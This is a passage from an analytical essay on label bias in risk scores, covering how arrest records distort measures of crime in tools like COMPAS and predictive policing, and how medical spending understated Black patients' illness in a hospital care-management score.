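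ProPublica dealt with this in Broward County by counting arrests during each person's first two years out of custody. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this reasonable, though time in jail may itself make a person more likely to offend. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, argues that a judge needs to know the chance of violence if a defendant goes free, and that rates among released defendants estimate exactly this. The paper accepts that applying these rates to a broader population takes further assumptions and that released defendants are probably less dangerous than others. But it argues against supporters of risk scores that if detained defendants really are far more dangerous, judges are already identifying them without a score. That is a fair challenge to the value of the scores, but it gives no reason to expect that scores calibrated for released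 people are also calibrated for the people judges detained.

### What labels alone cannot reveal

The argument has a weak point. It shows that a calibrated score *can* be biased against a group, not that any particular score is. Return to the people with a score of 16 percent in Ashby and Brook, and forget how many offenders the police arrest. These are three of the possibilities:

| Share of offenders arrested, Ashby / Brook | Offending at a score of 16%, Ashby / Brook | Effect of equal treatment at that score |
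|---|---|---|
| 80% / 40% | 20% / 40% | Too harsh on Ashby |
| 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | Fair to both |
| 40% / 80% | 40% / 20% | Too harsh on Brook |

All the rows produce the same arrests, so no amount of arrest data can distinguish them. Neither the score's calibration nor the fact that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime is therefore enough to show whether the score is fair to Ashby. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* likewise calls label biases in medical data "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data."

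Researchers can calculate how much label bias it would take to change a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS by treating the arrest records of Black defendants as accurate and asking how many white defendants would have to have reoffended without being arrested. If these hidden reoffenders made up 4 percent of white defendants, COMPAS might fail the kind of calibration test that Flores and colleagues used, depending on the hidden reoffenders' scores. At 7 percent, it would fail regardless of their scores. Since 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, the 7 percent figure would mean that police had missed about 15 percent of white reoffenders.

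A different test compares the races at each of the ten scores. In that test, as few as 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough if all of them had a score of 8. This is a worst case, and Fogliato and colleagues expect hidden reoffenders to be spread across the scale. The test also measures whether a gap is statistically significant, not whether it is large.

They also asked what would happen if white and Black defendants had reoffended at the same rate, which would require 12 percent of white defendants to be hidden reoffenders. For most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between flagged and unflagged defendants, the gaps in error rates were larger than the ones ProPublica had published, even though such gaps are usually attributed to unequal base rates.

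Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score for people sentenced in Pennsylvania's courts, and it appeared to overstate the risk of white offenders. But the direction of the bias was uncertain. The score could have been calibrated to offending if about 7 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, and it could have understated white offenders' risk if many more had.

Some methods are meant to use the arrest labels themselves to estimate the share of reoffenders whom police miss. One assumes that police catch offenders in a group at a constant rate and that some types of people are certain to reoffend. Those people's arrest rate must then equal the rate at which police catch offenders, so the method uses the highest arrest rate in the group to estimate it. On the COMPAS data, this method put the missed share at 12 to 18 percent for white defendants and 7 to 12 percent for Black defendants,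 depending on the model. Another method, which assumes that the features determine exactly who reoffends, gave 54 to 55 percent for white defendants and 42 to 44 percent for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues attribute the results to poor models and to assumptions that are unlikely to hold.

A second label can help, but only if researchers know something about how people produced it. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if a second label depends on the target and its errors are unrelated to group, then a score that is miscalibrated between groups on that label must also be miscalibrated on the target. Finding no miscalibration on the second label is weaker evidence, because a noisy label can hide a real gap. Researchers again cannot tell from the labels alone whether the errors are related to group. The blood tests in the diabetes survey are convincing because the survey offered them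 to everyone, whether or not the person had a doctor.

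## Arrest as a measure of crime

To tell how far arrests misstate offending, researchers need a measure of offending that does not depend on whom the police catch. They have used health surveys for drug offenses, the movements of drivers' phones for speeding, and victims' descriptions of offenders for violence. The gap between arrests and offending varies widely by offense, and for some violent crimes it runs in the opposite direction from the gap for drugs.

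### Drugs

Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offenses more than twice as often.

In Seattle the gap was far wider. In 2005 and 2006, 67 percent of the people police arrested there for selling drugs other than marijuana were Black, while 8 percent of the city's residents were Black. In a 2008 report, Katherine Beckett compared these arrests with evidence on the local drug trade. Several data sources suggested that most sellers were white, according to the summary in the Task Force on Race and Criminal Justice's *Racial Disparity in Drug Law Enforcement* (2011). Beckett and two colleagues had found a similar Black share, 64 percent, in a 2006 study of earlier arrests.

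That is enough to set a rough lower limit on the gap. If as many as half of the sellers had been Black, a Black seller would have been about twice as likely to be arrested as any other seller (67 to 33). If a quarter had been Black, a Black seller would have been about six times as likely. These ratios are per seller, not per sale, so they would overstate the gap if Black sellers made more sales each.

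Beckett attributed the racial gap in drug arrests mainly to the police department's focus on crack cocaine. Crack accounted for 74 percent of planned arrests for selling serious drugs. About 73 percent of the people arrested for selling it were Black, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those arrested for selling any other serious drug. An officer who treated all crack sellers alike would still have contributed to the gap, so this is an example of structural bias, which is disadvantage that comes from how an institution works, whether or not anyone intends it. Beckett found little overlap between the places residents complained about and the places where police made planned arrests, though criminologists have since disagreed about how well complaints and crime rates explain drug arrests.

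*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared estimated drug use with drug arrests across Oakland, California. The researchers built a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents who match the census block by block, and used a national health survey to estimate how many in each part of the city used illegal drugs. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly poor, nonwhite neighborhoods as elsewhere.

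Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells forecasts of where crime will happen. For each day of 2011, the algorithm picked places for extra patrols. These patrols would have reached Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, so it reproduced the racial pattern without any data on race.

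The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions, and the company does not forecast drug crime. Another objection is that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not selling. Street dealing probably explains some of the clustering, but it seems unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference.

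### Speeding

Phone data give a more direct measure of behavior. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) compared speeding with speeding enforcement in ten cities. The time drivers spent speeding had almost no correlation with a neighborhood's racial makeup, but in several cities police concentrated enforcement in small areas whose residents were not typical of the city. These areas were mostly nonwhite in some cities and mostly white in others. After adjusting for actual speeding, enforcement was moderately heavier in nonwhite neighborhoods on average across the ten cities.

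*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) compares individual drivers, using 19 million location records from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers traveling at the same speed. A minority driver with the same chance of a ticket as a white driver would therefore be speeding about 19 to 25 percent less.

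The estimate rests on only about 1,400 tickets, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School, and Lyft drivers have more reason than most people to avoid tickets. According to a Cato Institute brief on an earlier version of the study, the researchers also found no racial difference in how often drivers sped again. They concluded that recidivism figures reflect the amount of policing as well as reoffending.

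Speed cameras ticket drivers without an officer choosing whom to stop. *Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* found that in Chicago, camera tickets matched the racial mix of drivers on a road more closely than police stops did. Black drivers were still more likely than others to get camera tickets, so police discretion may not explain the whole gap in tickets.

This evidence shows that people who behave alike can have records that differ by a quarter or more. It does not show directly that the COMPAS labels were wrong, because ProPublica left traffic tickets out of its count of new arrests.

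### Violence

Many researchers consider arrests for violent crime a much fairer measure. Police have less discretion over violent crimes than over drug possession, and the racial mix of offenders described by victims in national surveys roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Skeem and Lowenkamp used arrests for violent crime when they tested a federal risk score for racial bias in 2016. In 2003, D'Alessio and Stolzenberg studied incidents that victims or witnesses had reported to the police. For robbery and assault, police were more likely to make an arrest when the offender was white, even after adjustment for many circumstances of the crime. For rape, race made no significant difference after adjustment.

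Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, repeated this test on a much larger scale. They took ten years of incidents, from 2007 to 2016, that police agencies in 16 states had reported to the FBI, and kept those with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. That left almost 3.5 million incidents:

| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
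|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, where 89 percent of simple assault offenders were Black, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57 percent of the offenders were Black, 54 percent led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But about half of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders took place in Memphis, compared with 5 percent of those by white offenders, so the low arrest rate there pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

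Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures. The city accounts for 36 percent of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and 2 percent of those by white offenders. Its arrest rate is 20 percent, compared with 43 percent in the rest of the state. These differences alone would produce a gap of about 8 points between the arrest rates for Black and white offenders, even if police in each place treated everyone identically. The actual gap was 14 points.

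Arrest rates are low in places with many Black offenders, most of whose victims are also Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. The data include too little information about cooperation to determine which explanation is right. Differences in reporting could also play a role, since an agency that leaves out unsolved cases will appear to solve a larger share of its cases.

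The researchers also tried to isolate the role of race with a regression but could not. In the full data, being white slightly raised the odds of arrest for assault and raised them by about 27 percent for robbery. But the result depended on which cases they looked at. White offenders were usually more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, though the difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers concluded that earlier studies reporting a single "effect" of race, including D'Alessio and Stolzenberg's, had used a model that does not fit the data. Another team had already found that when Black and white people committed a crime together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offender.

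Differences in arrest rates between places are a problem for a risk score even if police in each place are even-handed. Suppose a score gives a 13 percent chance of arrest for simple assault and is calibrated in both Memphis and Nashville. If each offender commits one assault, the chance of committing an assault that police hear about is 50 percent in Memphis (0.13/0.26) and 24 percent in Nashville (0.13/0.54). Differences between offenses are also a problem. Police make an arrest in about three in ten reported rapes and six in ten reported aggravated assaults, so a score trained on arrests for violent crime will tend to understate the risk that sex offenders pose.

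All of this concerns crimes that police know about, but in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. The chance that a crime leads to an arrest is the chance that someone reports it times the chance that police then arrest the offender, so a difference in reporting could cancel out a difference in arrest rates. For the two to cancel, victims of Black offenders would have to report simple assault about 1.3 times as often as victims of white offenders (57/43), and robbery about 1.9 times as often. Black victims generally report more often, and most violence is between people of the same race, so some canceling is likely. This may be why the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix of offenders victims describe in surveys, even though arrest rates for reported crimes differ by race.

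The case for using violent arrests to measure crime is therefore partly right. Violent arrests show no sign of the large bias against Black people found in drug arrests, and for robbery and assault they may understate Black offending relative to white offending. But a rough match in the national totals does not make arrests a fair measure for a particular city, offense or defendant. The 16 states did not include Florida, the records mostly count Hispanic people as white, and some of the people arrested will have been innocent.

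### How large a gap would change the findings on COMPAS

COMPAS's general recidivism scale pools drug arrests, assaults and everything else, so nobody knows which way the errors in its labels lean overall. The 2020 sensitivity analysis by Fogliato and colleagues gets around this by trying out different numbers of hidden reoffenders. Here is how it works for error rates, using ProPublica's counts:

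1. As before, treat the records of Black defendants as complete. (The method also works without this simplification.)
2. Choose how many white reoffenders the police missed. Of the 2,454 white defendants, 966 had a new arrest, or 39 percent. Another 296 hidden reoffenders would bring the rate up to 51 percent, the same as for Black defendants.
3. Move those 296 people from the "no new arrest" rows of the table to the "reoffended" rows. Nobody knows how many of them COMPAS had flagged, so try every possibility from none to all.
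4. Recalculate the error rates each time.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Flagged people who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, no hidden reoffenders flagged | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, hidden reoffenders flagged as often as known ones | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| White, all hidden reoffenders flagged | 4% | 37% | 94% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |

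Both of the gaps ProPublica found remain in every row. The false positive rate for white defendants is at most 29 percent, and their false negative rate is at least 37 percent. The false positive gap is narrower than ProPublica's only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23 percent of the hidden reoffenders, and the false negative gap is narrower only if it had flagged more than 52 percent of them, so at least one gap is always wider than ProPublica reported.

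Northpointe's defense is more fragile. If COMPAS had flagged more than about 33 of the 296 hidden white reoffenders, flagged white defendants would have reoffended more often than flagged Black defendants, and the same flag would have been too harsh on Black defendants. Northpointe's other claim, that the score ranks people equally well in both races, is also weaker. If 12 percent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84, compared with 0.69 in the records.

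The thresholds for the calibration test, 4 and 7 percent, and the 12 percent used here translate into these gaps in the chance of arrest:

| Hidden reoffenders, as a share of white defendants | How much likelier police were to catch a Black reoffender | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | COMPAS might fail the calibration test |
| 7% | 18% | COMPAS would fail it |
| 12% | 31% | Both races reoffended equally often |

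Gaps of this size are realistic for some offenses. The Florida drivers' gap was 24 to 33 percent, and the gap for selling drugs in Seattle was probably at least 100 percent. If COMPAS had been tested only on arrests for such offenses, its apparent calibration by race would be little help in judging whether it was fair. For assault, the national gap is in the opposite direction, which would mean that the hidden reoffenders were mostly Black and that COMPAS understated their risk. But that gap comes largely from differences between cities, and Broward is one county, so the gap may be much smaller there.

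In the worst case for the test that compares the races at each score, all 20 hidden reoffenders had a score of 8. To rule out such lopsided cases, Fogliato and colleagues limited the hidden reoffenders at each score to a tenth of the known ones. Thirty hidden reoffenders, with scores of 6, 7 and 8, were still enough to overturn the result. With so few people needed, the result is weak evidence of fairness, but that does not make it evidence of unfairness.

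### When patrols follow arrests

So far the chance of arrest has been fixed, but it can change in response to earlier arrests if police patrol where past records show the most crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. One officer covers two areas, and the urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, marked with the area where it happened. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area marked on it. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds a ball for that area to the urn.

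Suppose an officer has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11 percent chance on a visit to B. A fair split would send 52 percent of patrols to B. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls, and d_A and d_B the chances of a discovery, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

n_B d_B / (n_A d_A + n_B d_B).

When half of the balls are B's, B's share of new balls is 52 percent. When 60 percent are B's, it is 62 percent, and when 90 percent are B's, it is 91 percent. B's share of new balls is always higher than its share of existing balls, so its share of the total keeps drifting upward. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all of the patrols, although it has only slightly more crime.

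If the two areas have the same crime rate, the loop does not run away in this sense, but it doesn't correct itself either. The split of patrols settles at a random value, and the balls in the urn at the start determine how likely each value is. If A starts with six balls and B with four, A will end up with 60 percent of patrols on average, but the final split in any one city could be far from that. If each area starts with one ball, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Past records can therefore make an unequal pattern of policing permanent even when crime rates are equal.

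Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the officer happens to be. Let w be the weight on discovered crimes and 1 − w the weight on reported ones, and let r_A and r_B be the reporting rates. The system settles when A's share of patrols, x, equals its share of new records:

x = [w d_A x + (1 − w) r_A] / [w (d_A x + d_B (1 − x)) + (1 − w)(r_A + r_B)].

If the crime rate is 20 percent in B and 10 percent in A, and discoveries and reports both reflect this accurately, B should get 67 percent of patrols. It gets that share if the police use only reported crimes (w = 0), 73 percent if they weight both kinds equally, 91 percent if they put nine-tenths of the weight on discoveries, and 100 percent if they use only discoveries. The loop is therefore most dangerous for offenses like drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, and much less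 dangerous for burglary, which victims tend to report.

Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with data from Oakland. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Estimated drug use differed much less, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so a fair split would have sent 61 percent of patrols to the first area. When the urn used only discovered crimes, it sent all patrols there. PredPol's algorithm, which learns from a moving window of recent data, did not settle at the right split either, and its results varied widely between runs. Lum and Isaac had seen the same tendency in their simulation. When they added 20 percent to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols, it predicted with steadily increasing confidence that most crime was in those places.

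A simple repair is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often the officer visits each area. If the officer goes to A on 90 percent of days, the department discards 90 percent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 percent of those discovered in B, which cancels out the effect of the extra visits. In the simulations, the urn then settled near the right split. The repair assumes that an officer is equally good at finding crime in both areas. That assumption fails if people in B use drugs on the street and people in A use them at home. If an officer in B therefore discovers twice as many offenses for the same amount of drug use, the original system would send every patrol to B and the repaired one would still send two-thirds there.

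These models simplify real policing, in which commanders respond to complaints and politics as well as to records. But even without forecasting software, a similar loop can arise for individuals. A high risk score may lead to closer supervision on probation, and closer supervision turns up more violations, which seem to confirm the score.

### Arrests on both sides of the model

Most risk scores also use earlier arrests as features, so uneven policing can distort the inputs as well as the label, as it did in Ashby and Brook. The two distortions reinforce each other. Where policing is heavy, people have more past arrests and are more likely to be arrested again than people who behave the same way elsewhere. Past arrests therefore predict new ones well, which gives developers good reason to weight them heavily.

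Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, on how lawyers there read arrest records. Three past arrests in a Black man's file "suggested only that he had been living in New Orleans," because police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, while three in a white man's file suggested serious trouble. A score that counts arrests the same way for everyone cannot make this distinction, and one that learned it from biased labels might get it wrong.

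Other inputs have similar faults. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether there is much crime in the person's neighborhood. Some tools use the charges that an officer enters at booking, before any prosecutor has reviewed them. Someone also has to decide whether to count old convictions for conduct that is now legal. The data on race, which any audit by race depends on, can also be unreliable. One study found that officers had recorded the same person's race inconsistently, except for people they had recorded as Black.

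Bao and colleagues find problems with the label besides missed crimes. Pretrial scores often predict "failure to appear," which people describe as flight risk, but many defendants miss a court date because of work, transport or child care. ProPublica's two-year window also runs past the end of many cases, so it counts arrests that have no bearing on whether a defendant was safe to release before trial. The researchers therefore argue that doing well on the COMPAS data does not show that a fairness method makes any real court fairer.

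Using convictions instead of arrests does not eliminate the effects of biased policing, even if courts are impartial. Courts can correct some mistaken arrests, but they cannot convict offenders whom police never arrested. If police arrest 40 of every 100 offenders in one group and 20 of every 100 in another, and courts convict three-quarters of the people arrested in each, the first group will have 30 convictions per 100 offenders and the second will have 15.

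Lu and Mungan (2026), in *Contagious Discrimination*, describe a less obvious way for the bias to spread. Most criminal cases end in plea bargains, in which the defendant accepts a penalty in exchange for avoiding a trial. How hard a defendant bargains depends partly on how much a clean record is worth, and it is worth less to someone who expects the police to bring new charges soon anyway. In their model, each person faces a chance p of being charged in each of two periods. A trial ends in conviction with probability q, which brings a penalty z and, in each period with a criminal record, a cost s from stigma. The harshest offer that a defendant will accept in the first period is

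qz − (1 − q)s − (1 − q)(1 − pq)s.

If two defendants each face a 50 percent chance of conviction, a penalty of 24 months, and stigma as bad as 6 months in jail, the one with a 20 percent chance of being charged in the next period will accept a plea deal of up to 6.3 months. The one with a 60 percent chance will accept up to 6.9 months. The defendant from the more heavily policed group, who is more likely to be charged later, therefore gets the longer sentence, even though the evidence is the same and the prosecutor does not know or care about the defendant's race.

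The difference is modest in this example, and Lu and Mungan offer a theory and don't measure how often the effect occurs. They cite evidence that defendants with worse prospects accept worse deals, such as studies of people held in jail before trial. The effect can occur even if the police are unbiased, because a defendant who wrongly expects unfair treatment will bargain the same way. Any score that later used sentence lengths and convictions from such a court would partly reflect policing, even though nobody in the courtroom had discriminated.

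## Medical spending as a measure of illness

Nobody knows how many crimes the defendants in Broward County committed, so arguments about the COMPAS labels depend on guesses about offenders the police missed. Obermeyer and colleagues had better information about the score that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. They had each patient's score, insurance bills and medical records, including diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. They could therefore check the score against spending, which was its label, and against a fairly direct measure of illness, which was its target.

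The study does not name the company behind the score. The Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the printed record of a 2024 hearing, identifies it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

### One score, two tests

The study covers primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 described themselves as Black, and 43,539 described themselves as white with no other race or ethnicity. Their average age was 51, and 63 percent were women. All of them had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the results. Seventy-one percent had commercial plans, and the rest had Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people over 65.

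The researchers compared each patient's score with the patient's outcome in the year the score covered. Because spending is an amount rather than a yes-or-no outcome, they used the looser definition of calibration, under which Black and white patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. They ran the test once with spending as the outcome and once with the number of active chronic conditions, a standard summary of how ill a person is.

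| Outcome | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the year | Median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending in the year | Top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | Score at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score passed the first test. Care for Black patients cost 3 or 4 percent more than care for white patients with similar scores. This gap was small and about the same across the scale, so an auditor with only the insurance data would have approved the score.

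The score fails the second test badly. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualify for the care program automatically, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score and the same chance of help from a nurse.

Counts of conditions depend on doctors' diagnoses, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers did not count deaths among these patients, but they estimated from earlier trials and long-term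 studies that the blood pressure gap corresponds to a 7.6 percent difference in death rates and the blood sugar gap to a 30 percent difference.

The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of the care program on this comparison. The program could have made an accurate score look wrong by improving the health of patients with high scores, but the hospital enrolled only a small share of its patients.

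### Why equal spending meant unequal illness

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on each Black patient than on each white patient. Part of this gap reflects a different mix of illnesses, since some conditions cost more to treat than others. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144, nearly two-thirds as large.

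Average spending on Black patients was nevertheless higher, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for white patients. Black patients were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2. Adding back the $1,801 suggests that the health system would have spent roughly $10,200 a year on them if it had treated them like white patients with as many conditions.

The score selected too few Black patients for how ill they were, but the higher average and the share of Black patients selected could each easily have misled an auditor. Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify. By a test of equal selection rates, the score favored Black patients.

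The type of care also differed. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9) but went to the emergency room almost twice as often and had more hospital stays. After adjustment for health, less of the spending on them went to specialists and inpatient surgery, and more went to emergency care and dialysis. This pattern suggests that some of them were treated only after an illness had become serious.

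The score can reflect these differences without any data on race, because a patient who rarely sees a specialist has smaller bills in both the past year and the next.

The study could not determine why the health system spends less on Black patients, but it reviews the likely reasons. Even with insurance, poorer patients may live far from a clinic, lack transportation or be unable to leave a job or a child. Some doctors perceive Black patients' pain differently, and many Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust medicine. In a trial in Oakland, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, and the patients who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Not all of these causes involve prejudice, but all lower the spending recorded in the data used to train the score.

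### Two estimates of the remedy

The study gives two sets of figures for how many more Black patients would be selected if the problem were fixed, and people often confuse them.

The larger figure comes from a simulation that starts with the commercial score and its 97th-percentile threshold. It compares a white patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swaps them if the Black patient has more chronic conditions. It repeats this with the next pair until the patients at the margin are equally healthy, which raises the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

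The simulation's result measures how unequal the standard was, and no hospital could expect to reproduce it with a better score. The simulation uses the conditions patients turned out to have during the year, which nobody knows when the score is calculated. It also swaps patients only across racial lines, so a very sick white patient below the threshold never replaces a healthier patient above it.

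The smaller figure comes from an experiment with new models. The researchers trained three of them on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. All three used the same method and left out race. Only the label differed: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. For each model, the table describes the patients in the top 3 percent of scores:

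| Label used in training | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions raised the Black share from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The 14.1 percent figure is lower than the 17.7 percent figure because it comes from a new cost model trained on the hospital's own patients, whereas Optum trained its score on national data. The two sets of figures therefore cannot be compared directly, for example by subtracting 17.7 from 26.7.

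Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models as performing similarly. That is reasonable for avoidable costs, where the model trained on chronic conditions did almost as well as the one trained on total costs. It is less accurate for total costs. The patients chosen by the chronic conditions model accounted for about a quarter less spending than those chosen by the cost model, which would matter to an organization that wanted only to find its most expensive patients. But they had about 40 percent more of the chronic conditions.

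The experiment shows that developers who make equally ordinary choices can end up selecting groups in which the share of Black patients differs by a factor of almost two. None of these percentages is the correct share, and the researchers do not claim that any of them is.

### What doctors corrected

Most patients reach the program through a doctor, so doctors could in principle have noticed that some of their Black patients were sicker than their scores suggested. The hospital enrolled 1.3 percent of the sample. To see how much the doctors' choices mattered, the researchers simulated other ways of filling the same number of places:

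| How the places are filled | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with the same scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| By worst predicted health among patients with the same scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| By highest predicted cost, ignoring the commercial score | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
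| By worst predicted health, ignoring the commercial score | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The second row shows the result if patients were chosen by lottery, with the number enrolled at each percentile of the commercial score unchanged. The Black share of actual enrollees was 0.9 points higher than under this lottery. It would have been 8.6 points higher if the patients with the worst predicted health at each percentile had been enrolled. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that may overstate the correction, since a difference of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83).

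The enrolled patients, whatever their race, also had no more chronic conditions than patients picked by the lottery would have had. Enrollment depended partly on administrative rules that the simulations ignore, such as which practice a patient attended and whether she had stayed continuously insured, so the results do not show that the doctors were careless. But they provide little evidence that a doctor who sees a biased score will adjust for it.

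A hospital that cannot replace its commercial score could use a second prediction, of health, to choose among patients with similar scores. In the simulation, this nearly doubled the share of chronic conditions among the patients enrolled, as the third row shows.

### The maker's replication

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the company, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores.

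The researchers and the company then tried a new label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the sample, features and training process the same and still left out race. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. The percentage is more informative than either count because the counts depend on the size of the data set.

This result shows that the bias extended beyond one hospital and that the company could remove most of it while still using cost. The researchers argue that changing the label can fix this kind of label bias without new statistical methods, but they admit that producing good labels takes knowledge of the field and repeated attempts.

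### When spending is the right label

Whether spending is a bad label depends on what the score is for. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs to predict spending itself, so calibration on spending is the right test, and this score passes it. Optum has defended its product as doing what it was designed to do, which is true when the score is used for budgeting.

The case for predicting cost is weaker, though still defensible, when a hospital uses the score to fill places in a care program. These programs are meant partly to save money, and patients with large future bills seem to offer the most savings. But evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that the programs do not reduce all kinds of spending. They mainly prevent sudden declines in health that put people in the hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A program would therefore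 save little on a patient whose large bills come from a planned operation or an expensive drug.

Avoidable costs are a better label for a program that aims to save money. In the experiment, the patients found by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5 percent of avoidable spending, compared with 18.7 percent for those found by the total-cost model. The Black share of the patients found was also higher, at 21.0 percent instead of 14.1 percent. A manager who cared only about savings would therefore have had a reason to change the label. Total spending is a defensible label mainly for a payer that is not trying to change what it spends.

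### Need and benefit

A stronger objection applies to all three labels. A place in the program does the most good for the patient whose health it would improve the most, who may not be the sickest. Let Y(0) be the number of hospital stays a patient would have without the program and Y(1) the number with it. The expected benefit for patients with features x is

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X = x],

but a score that predicts need estimates only E[Y(0) | X = x]. Ranking patients by need is the same as ranking them by benefit only if the benefit always rises with need.

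In an invented example, a man with advanced heart and kidney failure would have 2.0 hospital stays a year without the program and 1.8 with it. A woman with poorly controlled diabetes would have 1.0 without it and 0.5 with it. The man has twice her need, but the program would prevent 0.5 stays a year for her and only 0.2 for him. A hospital cannot learn this from ordinary records, because each patient either enrolls or does not, so it sees only one of the two numbers. It could learn more by offering some places by lottery and comparing the patients who won a place with those who did not.

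The study assumes, as the industry does, that the neediest patients benefit most from the program. Its results therefore do not prove that the Black patients who missed out would have gained more than the white patients who got in. The barriers that keep a patient from seeing specialists might also keep her from meeting with a nurse, which would limit how much the program could help her. But if the nurse arranges transportation and appointments, the program might help her more than it helps other patients.

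This uncertainty does not justify using cost as the label. Nobody has shown that spending predicts benefit better than illness does, and the laboratory results suggest that it predicts benefit less well. Regular attention from a nurse can plausibly improve high blood pressure and uncontrolled blood sugar, and Black patients had more of both than White patients at every level of the score.

### Diagnoses are also a biased record

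The count of chronic conditions depends on doctors' diagnoses, so it too will miss more illness in a group that sees doctors less often.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found this problem in survey data on diabetes, which included a blood test for everyone as well as participants' reports of doctors' diagnoses. The data covered about 18,000 people aged 18 to 70, surveyed between 2011 and 2018. A model trained on diagnoses understated the risk of diabetes for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though its inputs included race and ethnicity. A model with the same inputs did not have this fault when its training label also counted people whose blood test showed diabetes. The errors therefore came from the diagnosis label rather than from inadequate inputs.

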